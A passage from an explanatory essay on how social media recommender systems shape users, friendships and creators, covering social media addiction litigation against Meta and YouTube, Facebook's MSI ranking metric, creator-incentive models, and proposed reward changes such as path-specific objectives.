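American courts have begun to consider whether companies are liable for such use. The first case to reach a verdict involved a young woman known as K.G.M., who used YouTube and Instagram compulsively from childhood. She alleged that the companies were negligent and failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News reported that her case centred on the apps' design rather than their content. This distinction matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) let her claims against Meta go to trial, although Meta argued that Section 230 barred them.

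On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies liable for her depression and anxiety and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). On the court's *Verdict Form*, jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility for the harm to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, but the plaintiff needed only nine votes on each claim, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

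Both companies asked for a new trial. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June and again rejected the Section 230 defence, Godoy reported for Reuters. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes Kuhl's ruling that the evidence was sufficient to find that Instagram's design features were "a substantial factor" in the harm. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta says that the plaintiff's legal theory is an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A higher court could accept this argument and overturn the verdict without disputing that the design harmed K.G.M.

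The verdict is a different kind of evidence from the experiments. Jurors in a civil case decide what is more likely than not for one person, so they could be right about K.G.M. even if the average user suffers no harm. They also weren't deciding whether a recommender had learned to lengthen her use, and features such as autoplay can lengthen use without any learning.

A second major trial opened on 18 August in a federal court in Oakland, California. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their consumer protection claims against Meta (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The states alleged that Meta designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that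 the company concentrated on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

The trial ended after eight days, before any ruling on these claims. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and quotes some critics who doubt that the terms would have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or a court had imposed them.

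The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift and which falls to one hour if rival platforms accept similar terms
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
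- no display of like counts
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Most of these terms restrict when and for how long Meta's systems can reach a teenager, but none changes what Meta may train a recommender to maximise. A teenager who keeps the personalised feed and uses it for 40 minutes a day could still see videos chosen to bring her daily use closer to two hours.

Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube have since also settled with two teenagers whose joint trial was due to begin in Los Angeles in early November (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Theirs was a test case, which courts use to see how juries respond before thousands of similar claims proceed. The California proceeding includes more than 3,000 cases, and more than 3,000 others are in federal court. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted in the article, thinks the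 companies have decent defences because a plaintiff would struggle to show that one particular feature harmed her. He believes they are settling even cases they might win to avoid risking a massive verdict. As of early November, K.G.M.'s was still the only one of these individual addiction claims that a jury had decided.

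## What happens to ties between people?

The standard model of a feed gives each user a separate environment, so it uses a friendship only to predict one person's clicks. If Mia usually likes Tom's photos, the recommender is more likely to show her the next one. The model leaves out how Tom is affected if she never sees it.

In an invented example, the recommender can show Mia either Tom's holiday photos or a stranger's cooking video. She has a 30% chance of commenting on the photos if she sees them, and a comment would lead Tom to spend 5 more minutes in the app.

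| Shown to Mia | Her minutes | Tom's expected extra minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's photos | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A stranger's video | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A recommender rewarded for the time Mia spends shows her the video, even though showing her the photos would bring the company more viewing overall. The logs record Tom's shorter visit as a response to his own feed and don't link it to what Mia saw.

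The company could add Tom's minutes to the reward, but that would still leave out whatever the comment meant to him beyond the time he spent in the app. A kind message he read once would count for less than an insult that kept him arguing all evening.

### Facebook puts interaction into the reward

Facebook tried something similar in 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the News Feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts that people might want to discuss with their friends. The company called its new measure *meaningful social interactions* (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a less public motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. Comments,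 likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The score was a weighted sum of predicted responses, like X's. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports the weights for early 2018. A like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, usually one with at least five different words, was worth 30. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, whether it was friendly or abusive.

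Facebook had about a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about who they interacted with than how they interacted. It also analysed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. In the invented example, this is like estimating how Mia's comment affects Tom.

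The multiplier for closeness is unusual because, if people engage more with friends' posts, a good predictor will already account for this. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan therefore sees the multiplier as an attempt to favour friends even if this reduces immediate engagement.

Another part of the score, *downstream MSI*, raised a post's rank if Facebook's models predicted that people beyond the viewer's friends, further along a chain of reshares, would comment on it or share it again.

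### What Facebook's researchers reported

The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, according to tests from August 2018 that Hagey and Horwitz describe. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse.

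Internal researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. An internal analysis from November 2018 found that links with more negative comments got more clicks.

The parties' accounts are weak evidence by themselves, since a party that has chosen to attack its opponents has a reason to blame Facebook. The finding about clicks is a correlation, and shocking news could attract both clicks and angry comments. The tests of downstream MSI are better evidence. Less false content spread when Facebook reduced downstream MSI's influence on political and health posts, a change the company made in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it to other posts. According to an internal memo, he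 said Facebook wouldn't do so if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a good answer to anyone who blames the 2018 change for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the researchers' narrower claim that the ranking changed what parties and publishers posted.

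Facebook later cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 and the weight on angry reactions to zero, but kept a high weight on comments. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan suggests that the change may have helped divisive posts even more, because starting an argument is a reliable way to get comments. He had no internal data from after the change to check this.

Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric was meant to strengthen relationships, but it counted interactions, and two people can exchange thirty comments without becoming closer. The reported studies measured comments, clicks and opinions of the feed, but none tracked friendships.

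### From friends to recommended strangers

Metz reports that by early 2019, Facebook's ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits and that ranking public content was a better strategy. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) describes the later shift away from friends. The US government had accused Meta of monopolising apps for keeping up with friends and family. The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the claim in November 2025, partly because so little of what people do on these apps still involves friends and family.

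In January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Over the previous two years, that share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Most of the lost share went to short videos by strangers, which Meta calls Reels.

A recommender can gain from this shift even if people like their friends' posts better on average, because it has far more strangers' videos to choose from. Suppose a user would love 1 in 100 of her friends' posts but only 1 in 1,000 strangers' videos. If her friends have written 50 new posts, there is about a 40% chance that she would love at least one. Among 10,000 strangers' videos, there is almost certainly at least one she would love, and a good recommender can find it.

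The court also describes other causes. Mobile networks became fast enough for video, and friend lists filled up with people users no longer knew well. People also began posting less in public and sending more private messages, which left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show.

Meta's experiments support the same conclusion. When Facebook increased friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and reduced it by 20% in others', time on the app hardly changed. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app than that group, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The court concluded that users want Reels, although in surveys they ask for more posts from friends. Habit or impulse could explain some of the extra use.

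These figures don't show that friendships have weakened. A group chat may help a friendship more than a public photo did. The share of time spent on friends' posts can also fall even if the number of minutes doesn't. For example, a user who once spent 30 minutes a day on Facebook, 22% of it on friends' posts, spent 6.6 minutes on those posts. If she now spends 40 minutes a day on Facebook, 17% of it on friends' posts, she spends 6.8 minutes on them.

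Evidence on friendships has to come from what people do with each other. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, people who left Facebook for four weeks spent more time with friends and family, which suggests that Facebook displaces some time together. But the participants gave up the whole service, including its messages and event invitations, so we can't separate out the effect of the ranking.

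### Friend recommendations change the network

Recommenders also suggest people to connect with. If Mia accepts a suggestion to add Sara, each can appear in the other's feed for years, and each can pass on what the other posts. A single recommendation therefore changes later choices for both users, whom the standard model treats as separate environments.

Ranking may also change what it means to add someone as a friend. In a 2018 presentation described by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a Facebook employee argued that a good ranking algorithm leaves almost no downside to adding people, because it hides their posts if they are dull. Adding a friend would then mean only that the person might one day share something interesting, rather than "I care about you". Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the presentation included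 no measurements of friendships.

LinkedIn's experiments provide much stronger evidence about the effects of new ties. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1973 that acquaintances, or weak ties, are especially useful for finding work, because close friends tend to hear about the same jobs. LinkedIn's engineers randomly varied how many weak and strong ties the site suggested to different members. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed five years of these experiments, which covered more than 20 million people, 2 billion new ties and 600,000 new jobs.

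Weaker ties led to more job changes, but only up to a point when the researchers measured strength by the number of mutual connections. By that measure, moderately weak ties helped most. When they measured strength by how often two people interacted, the weakest ties helped most. Strong ties were more useful in less digital industries.

A site that rewards its recommender for accepted invitations could miss these benefits. People probably accept more invitations from those with whom they share many contacts, and these are strong ties by the first measure. LinkedIn could reward its recommender for job changes instead, but they are rare and may come months after the recommendation. The experiment compares individual members, so it can't show how many jobs the whole network gained. If an acquaintance's tip helps one member get a job that another would have got, the results include the first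 member's gain but may miss the other's loss.

Suggesting friends of friends could also affect opinions. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated people who influence their contacts' opinions and replace some of those contacts. When the recommender favoured linking people who had many contacts in common, the network split into close-knit groups and opinions polarised, even though the recommender didn't use opinions to choose whom to suggest. Some simulated people shifted their opinions towards those of people they disagreed with, and others shifted away. In a population with both kinds, linking people who had few contacts in common made opinions more moderate.

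This result depends on how the simulated people influence each other. LinkedIn's experiment measured jobs, so it can't be used to check the result. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed changed whom real users followed, but the feed may have done this through the posts it showed rather than by suggesting accounts.

### Likes as rewards for posting

A user can also be seen as an agent whose action is posting and whose reward is other people's likes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people adjust their posting in response to likes in the same way that laboratory animals adjust how fast they press a lever for food.

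In their model, a user chooses how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and waiting means going without likes. In a simple version, a gap of τ days has an effort cost of C/τ and a waiting cost of Rτ, where R is the average rate of likes she has come to expect. The total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C / R)

so if her likes become four times as frequent, she should post twice as often.

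The researchers fitted their model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. For about 70% of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Gaps between posts on Instagram were about 18% (8 hours) shorter when a user's expected rate of likes was high than when it was low, and gaps on the forums were 8 to 18% shorter.

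Likes might not be the cause, since during a holiday, for example, people may have more to post and their friends may have more time to respond. Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes for 25 minutes. Participants received 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. They waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce (p = 0.013). This is good evidence that likes affect posting in a short session, but the evidence for effects over months is observational.

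In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users. A model combining learning from likes with habit fitted the users' posting better than Lindström and colleagues' model did. The most frequent posters relied more on habit, so hiding likes might reduce their posting the least. The researchers found no relationship between users' wellbeing and how strongly they relied on habit or how quickly they learned from likes.

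Likes can influence what people post as well as when. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and retweets than usual for outrage expressed more of it afterwards. The daily effect was small. The researchers' model predicted that someone who averaged 5 likes and retweets but got 10 for an outraged tweet would express 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. In two experiments with 240 participants in total, the researchers controlled the feedback and again found that people learned from it. People also copied the norms around them. Those in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes than those in moderate networks.

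A recommender affects this learning because it decides who sees each post. If outraged posts get more comments, a recommender using an MSI-style score shows them to more people, so their authors get more likes. The authors then post more outrage, which gives the recommender more of it to show. This can happen without the recommender planning it or any viewer's interests changing. Some evidence supports each step, but these studies didn't test the whole loop on a platform.

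### What ordinary A/B tests miss

Companies try out new rankings in live tests, often called A/B tests. These tests measure the full effect of a change only if one person's feed doesn't affect how other people behave. That assumption often fails on a social network.

Suppose a company tests a feed that shows friends' posts half as often and fills the space with videos. It gives the new feed to 1% of users, who spend 5% more time in the app. A typical poster loses half of her views from 1% of her friends, so her total views from friends fall by only 0.5%. She is also probably in the control group, where the company would treat any drop in her posting as normal behaviour. The company sees the 5% gain and releases the feed to everyone, so she now loses half of her views from friends. Lindström and colleagues estimated that a 1% change in the expected rate of likes on Instagram changed the gap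 between posts by 0.34%. If this holds for much larger changes and likes fall in proportion to views, she will wait roughly a fifth longer between posts, so her friends will have less to see.

The same problem limits what we can learn from Facebook's 20% test. People spent about the same time on the app when their own feeds contained more friends' posts, but the test couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed contained more of them, which might encourage people to post. Meta's staff blamed the shortage of friends' posts on people sharing less, and according to an internal Instagram presentation, ranking was unlikely to be the reason these posts made up a shrinking share of the feed. The staff may be right, but a test of individual viewers can't rule out that ranking caused people to share less.

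A/B tests can also underestimate benefits. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook plan, proposed testing three ways of reducing inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence, two of which were limits on reshares. The three test groups would together contain 3% of users, and a control group would contain another 1%. Suppose each person who sees a rumour passes it on to an average of 1.1 others, so that it keeps spreading, and a limit would reduce this to 0.9. If the limit applied to everyone, a typical rumour would stop after reaching about ten people. If it applied to 1% of users, the average would fall only to 1.098, and the rumour would keep spreading. The test would measure the change in those users' own feeds but miss most of the benefit.

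Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning everyone in a town, school or group of friends to the same feed. They then have fewer units to compare, so they need a larger experiment to detect the same effect. Some of the effect also still spreads through ties between groups.

### The cost of leaving alone

An app's value to one person also depends on who else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this with American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the students would need to be paid, or would pay, to have their fellow students deactivate too. The answers could determine what participants were paid and whether they had to deactivate.

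On average, students wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. A standard calculation would count the $59 and $47 as the apps' benefit to users. Students' willingness to pay for everyone to leave suggests that much of this value comes from not being left out, and that many students would prefer a world without the apps they use.

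The students had never experienced their whole university leaving TikTok, so they may have misjudged how they would feel about it. Their answers still show a weakness in using retention as a reward. A recommender receives the same reward whether a student returns because she enjoys the videos or because her classmates will be talking about them. The experiment measured how much students valued whole apps, so we can't tell from it how much of the trap comes from the recommender and how much from having all one's classmates on the same app.

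## What does a model with one agent and one user leave out?

Besides users' friends, the standard model leaves out the company that writes the reward formula and the creators who make the items. It also leaves out the possibility that users act on what they know about the feed. Including any of these can overturn a conclusion that seems to hold when the model contains only a recommender and a user.

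### The company as a slow optimiser

Engineers at a company keep revising the recommender, including its reward formula, which a Markov decision process treats as fixed. *AgentX* (2026), which presents a system for automating this work, describes how engineers usually do it. They form a hypothesis, change the code, run an A/B test and work out what caused the result. This cycle resembles the loop between a feed and its user. The action is a new version of the recommender, the reward is whatever the company measures in the test, and one step can take weeks.

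A hypothetical company has a myopic recommender that scores one post at a time, as X's does. Its engineers test three changes.

| Change | Clicks on the first day | Visits in week six |
|---|---|---|
| Larger thumbnails | +1.0% | −0.2% |
| Fewer repeated posts | 0.0% | +0.3% |
| More weight on replies | −0.5% | +0.6% |

The company keeps only the larger thumbnails if it judges changes by first-day clicks, but keeps the other two changes if it judges by visits in week six. The recommender's discount factor is 0 in both cases, yet by using week-six visits the company has selected for effects that take six weeks to appear.

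A feed that can't plan ahead may therefore still become good at forming habits. Suppose the extra weight on replies raised visits because people kept coming back to arguments. The recommender has no incentive to create this habit, since its score for each post stops at the immediate response. But if we draw a causal influence diagram with the company's choice of weights as the decision, there is a path through the user's habits to the goal:

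weights → posts shown → user's habits → visits in week six

By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, this diagram allows an incentive to control users' habits. The incentive belongs to the company.

This also affects who is responsible. In the example, the algorithm only applied the weights it was given. People chose visits as the measure and six weeks as the period, and they could have asked users whether they were glad to be back. They may not have intended to encourage arguments, but they kept a change without finding out why it worked. Similarly, when Mark Zuckerberg resisted extending a limit on viral posts if it would reduce "meaningful social interaction" on Facebook too much, he was deciding what the ranking system was for.

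Calling a company an optimiser is a simplification, because it can choose only among changes somebody has proposed, its test results are noisy, and its managers also worry about revenue, the law and its reputation.

Automation may speed up the search for improvements. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language model agents at YouTube that propose changes to a reinforcement learning model that ranks videos on the page where people watch them. The agents screen their ideas offline, then try the best ones in live tests, which YouTube judges by its main business metrics. On average, their improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' conventional launches on the YouTube-wide metric. In the benchmark *AutoRSE* (2026), agents improved recommenders mostly through engineering refinements, and ideas from human experts and recent research still led to much larger gains than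 the agents' own. As agents take over more of the testing, choosing the metric becomes a larger part of what people at the company decide.

### Creators who leave

The standard model treats the supply of videos as fixed. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows how this can harm users, using an example with two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves. If the recommender shows everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves, and three users are left with someone they like much less. The recommender could keep both creators by sending the second one a user who only slightly prefers the first.

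Suppose each user gets 10 points from their favourite creator and 2 from the other, except for the nearly indifferent user, who gets 10 from the first creator and 9 from the second.

| | Total points in the first period | Total in each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite | 80 | 56 |
| One user redirected | 79 | 79 |

A longer horizon wouldn't solve this problem for a recommender that plans for each user separately, because the change benefits three other people and gives the redirected user nothing, now or later.

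A company may also direct attention to creators for reasons that have little to do with users' enjoyment. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that earns money from advertising. Its most profitable algorithm shows viewers some posts that have negative value for them, because exposure encourages creators to produce more. These recommendations would look like mistakes in a model without creators.

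### Creators who adapt

Creators who stay can change what they make. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study this as an *exposure game*. Each creator chooses what kind of item to make, and the recommender gives each item a score m for how well it matches a given user. The chance that it shows her a particular item is

e^(m/T) / (the sum of e^(m/T) over all creators' items)

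where T is the *temperature*. When T is close to 0, the best match nearly always wins. A higher T spreads exposure more evenly, as happens when a recommender explores. The researchers look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no creator can gain exposure by changing only their own.

In this game, exploration can reduce variety, even though giving unusual items a chance seems likely to increase it. Suppose half of all listeners like jazz and half like metal, and four musicians make crossover songs that score 0.71 as a match for both groups. Each musician gets 25% of the exposure. A jazz song would score 1 with jazz fans and 0 with metal fans.

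| If one musician switches to jazz | Share among jazz fans | Share among metal fans | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 (little exploration) | 86% | 0% | 43% |
| T = 1 (a lot of exploration) | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |

When the recommender explores little, the musician gains from specialising because jazz fans reliably get the jazz song. When it explores a lot, it sends jazz fans to the other musicians most of the time anyway, so specialising in jazz doesn't win enough of them to make up for the lost metal fans.

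Hron and colleagues proved that at a high enough temperature, no creator can gain more than a tiny amount by moving away from content aimed at the average user. They also fitted recommenders to real film and music ratings and calculated where simulated creators would settle. At a temperature of 1, the creators bunched together. These calculations show what a recommender would reward, not how real film-makers or musicians behave. The model assumes that all creators are equally skilled, know what users like and can make anything. In some versions of the game, there is no equilibrium in which each creator settles on one kind of item, so creators might never stop changing what they make.

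As with friends' posts, an ordinary A/B test would probably miss such effects, because each creator's work reaches users in both groups and because creators need time to adapt. Hron and colleagues suggest that companies run a model of creators before releasing a new algorithm, to see what the algorithm would reward.

### Clickbait and quality in equilibrium

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators choose both how good to make an item and how much clickbait to add. In a simple case of their model, two creators compete for one user, and winning is worth 1 point. An item with quality q and clickbait b has these properties:

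- Its engagement is q + b.
- Its value to the user is 1 + q − b.
- It costs its creator q, because clickbait is free.

The recommender picks the item with the higher engagement, but the user refuses any item with a value below 0. Each creator therefore adds clickbait (b) until the item's value falls to 0, which happens when b = 1 + q, where q is the item's quality. Engagement is then 1 + 2q, so the recommender picks the item with the higher quality.

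In equilibrium, each creator picks quality q at random, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. If one creator does this and the other chooses a quality of 0.7, the second creator wins 70% of the time, for an expected prize of 0.7, and pays 0.7, so it breaks even on average. It would also break even with any other choice between 0 and 1, and a quality above 1 costs more than the prize, so neither creator can do better by changing strategy.

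The better of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the user gets an item with an average quality of 2/3 and clickbait of 5/3. The table compares this with two other ways of ranking, assuming that creators add no clickbait when it doesn't help them.

| Ranking | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
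| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking a fixed set of items by engagement could serve the user better than choosing at random, because better items get more engagement. Once creators respond to the ranking, it serves the user worse than random choice. Creators invest in quality, but they add enough clickbait to cancel all of the benefit.

Immorlica and colleagues also found that average quality falls when clickbait takes more effort to produce. They suggest that a platform could raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game it. In the small example, if clickbait takes half as much effort as quality, the average quality that the user sees falls from 0.67 to 0.14, but the average value to her rises from 0 to 0.08 because there is less clickbait. This makes the advice less attractive, since a platform that cared about its users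 might prefer clickbait to be hard to produce.

Some results depend on users being alike. When users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by engagement is sometimes better for them than choosing content at random. It can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator can hope to win only a small part of the audience and so invests little.

The model predicts that better items will contain more clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, treating an angry tone as clickbait and likes as quality. Angrier tweets got more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

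### Users who train their feeds

Users can plan ahead too. In a hypothetical example, a user would get 1 point of enjoyment from a cat video. She expects that watching it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.2 points each, instead of the usual mixture worth 0.5 each. She would gain 1 point from the video but lose 3 from the recommendations, so she scrolls past. The recommender records a lack of interest in a video she wanted to see.

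In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so any average difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second only 6.4, though participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about the public's taste in music. Those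 expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain this second result. Participants expecting recommendations seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm what they liked.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing similar things on real platforms. Some said they had clicked "like" on songs they disliked to get more of the same genre. The percentage is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 other people and also found that most had tried to influence their recommendations.

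A click can therefore be an attempt to influence the algorithm as well as a sign of taste. Cen and colleagues point out that this can make the results of a live test misleading. If a new recommender gets more likes, users may prefer its suggestions, or they may dislike them and be working harder to correct them. A change in clicks after a new algorithm is introduced could also be mistaken for a change in taste.

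YouTube's off-policy learning uses importance weights to correct for differences in how often the old and new policies show a video. This correction assumes that a user in a given recorded state would respond to the video in the same way under both policies. If she responds differently because she has noticed how the new policy works, reweighting the old records won't reveal the difference.

It's uncertain how much users' strategic behavior matters on real platforms. Boutilier and colleagues, who work at Google, expect users to behave strategically only to a limited extent, and often cooperatively. But they use "strategic" narrowly, and wouldn't usually count someone who clicks "like" on a song to get more by the same artist. Cen and colleagues told the participants in their experiment how the algorithm worked, whereas most users have to guess. Their experiment is good evidence that people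 adapt to what they believe about a recommender, but we can't infer from it how much of the data in a company's logs this affects.

### What a fuller model contains

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common form for models with several parties. Each party has an internal state, a rule for how that state changes in response to what the others do, and a rule for what the party does next. The recommender recommends, viewers click and creators upload, and each party's actions affect the others' next states.

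One of their examples models a viewer's boredom. After each video, she keeps half of her attention and gains an amount equal to the video's quality. Her watch time is the video's quality multiplied by her attention. If quality stays at 1, her attention and watch time both settle at 2. A single video of quality 0.5 then cuts her watch time to 1. If all later videos also have quality 0.5, her attention gradually falls to 1 and her watch time to 0.5. A test that ended after the first lower-quality video would miss a third of the eventual drop in watch time.

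A full model would connect many such viewers to creators. Dean and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied the two groups separately. Researchers who model viewers typically track one person over time, while those who model creators look for an equilibrium among competitors. The model could also include the company, whose state is its current business goal and whose output is the reward formula.

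Boutilier and colleagues would also include creators' skills, costs and beliefs about their audience. They add a *social choice function*, a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In the eight-user example, redirecting one user takes 1 point from her and gives three others 8 points each in every later period. This is acceptable under a rule that adds up points, but not under one that says no user may lose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, outside simple cases, no rule for combining people's preferences can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so mathematics can't settle which rule to use.

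Such a model needs data that platforms rarely have. Platforms log what creators upload, but not what it cost to make or what the creators expected to earn. Asking creators may not help, because they have a reason to overstate the audience they need.

The calculations also become much harder with more users and creators. Eight users can be assigned to two creators in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and 100 users in about 10³⁰ ways. A recommender that solves each user's case separately avoids this problem. Games between creators may have several equilibria or none, and then the model doesn't give a single prediction.

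### Why keep the simple model?

A small model lets researchers trace a result to the assumption that produced it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation and Sparr's gave different results, and both were simple enough to identify a likely cause, the rule for clicks. If the simulations had also included creators, advertisers and users with theories about the algorithm, the difference could have had many explanations.

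Dean and colleagues recommend using simple models to anticipate effects on society, for much the same reason. They also argue that researchers learn something when a model fails. They cite an experiment which found that a person's enjoyment of a type of item changes with repetition, contrary to a standard assumption of bandit recommenders.

The model with one agent and one user can also be useful when its predictions fail. It predicts that a recommender trained on engagement over several months will sometimes accept fewer clicks now to change what a user wants, and that a myopic recommender, which considers only immediate engagement, will not. If an experiment found that both changed users equally, the recommender's planning could not explain the change. Researchers would then have reason to examine how the company chose its metrics and what content creators had learned to make.

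## Can the reward or the training be changed so that users are not steered?

Researchers have proposed changing how a recommender learns from its reward, what the reward measures, and who chooses the feed. Platforms already use short horizons, survey answers and user controls. The evidence for the more ambitious training methods comes from tests on simulated users.

### Shortening the horizon

A recommender with a discount factor of 0 gains nothing from changing a user in a way that raises only later rewards. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on systems that can change people's preferences, point out that a shorter horizon also rules out influence that takes more steps than the system looks ahead. But a short horizon also leaves out long-term harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

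A short horizon also reduces engagement, as the test of SlateQ on YouTube's users showed, and it doesn't stop a company from selecting versions of the recommender that change users. Context swapping, the proposed remedy for such selection, made no significant difference on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site.

### Leaving out reward gained through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a recommender that plans ahead but gets no reward for clicks it gains by changing the user's preferences. They designed the method for *delicate* parts of the environment, such as political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Engineers using it wouldn't have to decide which beliefs users ought to hold.

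A recommendation can affect clicks by two routes:

recommendation → clicks

recommendation → user's later interests → clicks

Ordinary training counts both. A *path-specific objective* counts only the direct route. To score a recommendation a, the system compares it with a default recommendation, d:

1. It predicts how the user's interests would develop if it showed d. Call the result Z(d).
2. It predicts the clicks from showing a to a user whose interests develop as Z(d), whatever a would really do to them.

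Ordinary training would use Z(a), the interests that a itself produces.

In the earlier example of a user with two possible interests, the user is more likely to click on A at first, but each showing of B raises her interest in B. If the default is A, the calculation keeps her chance of clicking on B at 0.3.

| Ten showings | Clicks counted by ordinary training | Clicks counted by the path-specific objective |
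|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Always B | 6.5 | 3.0 |

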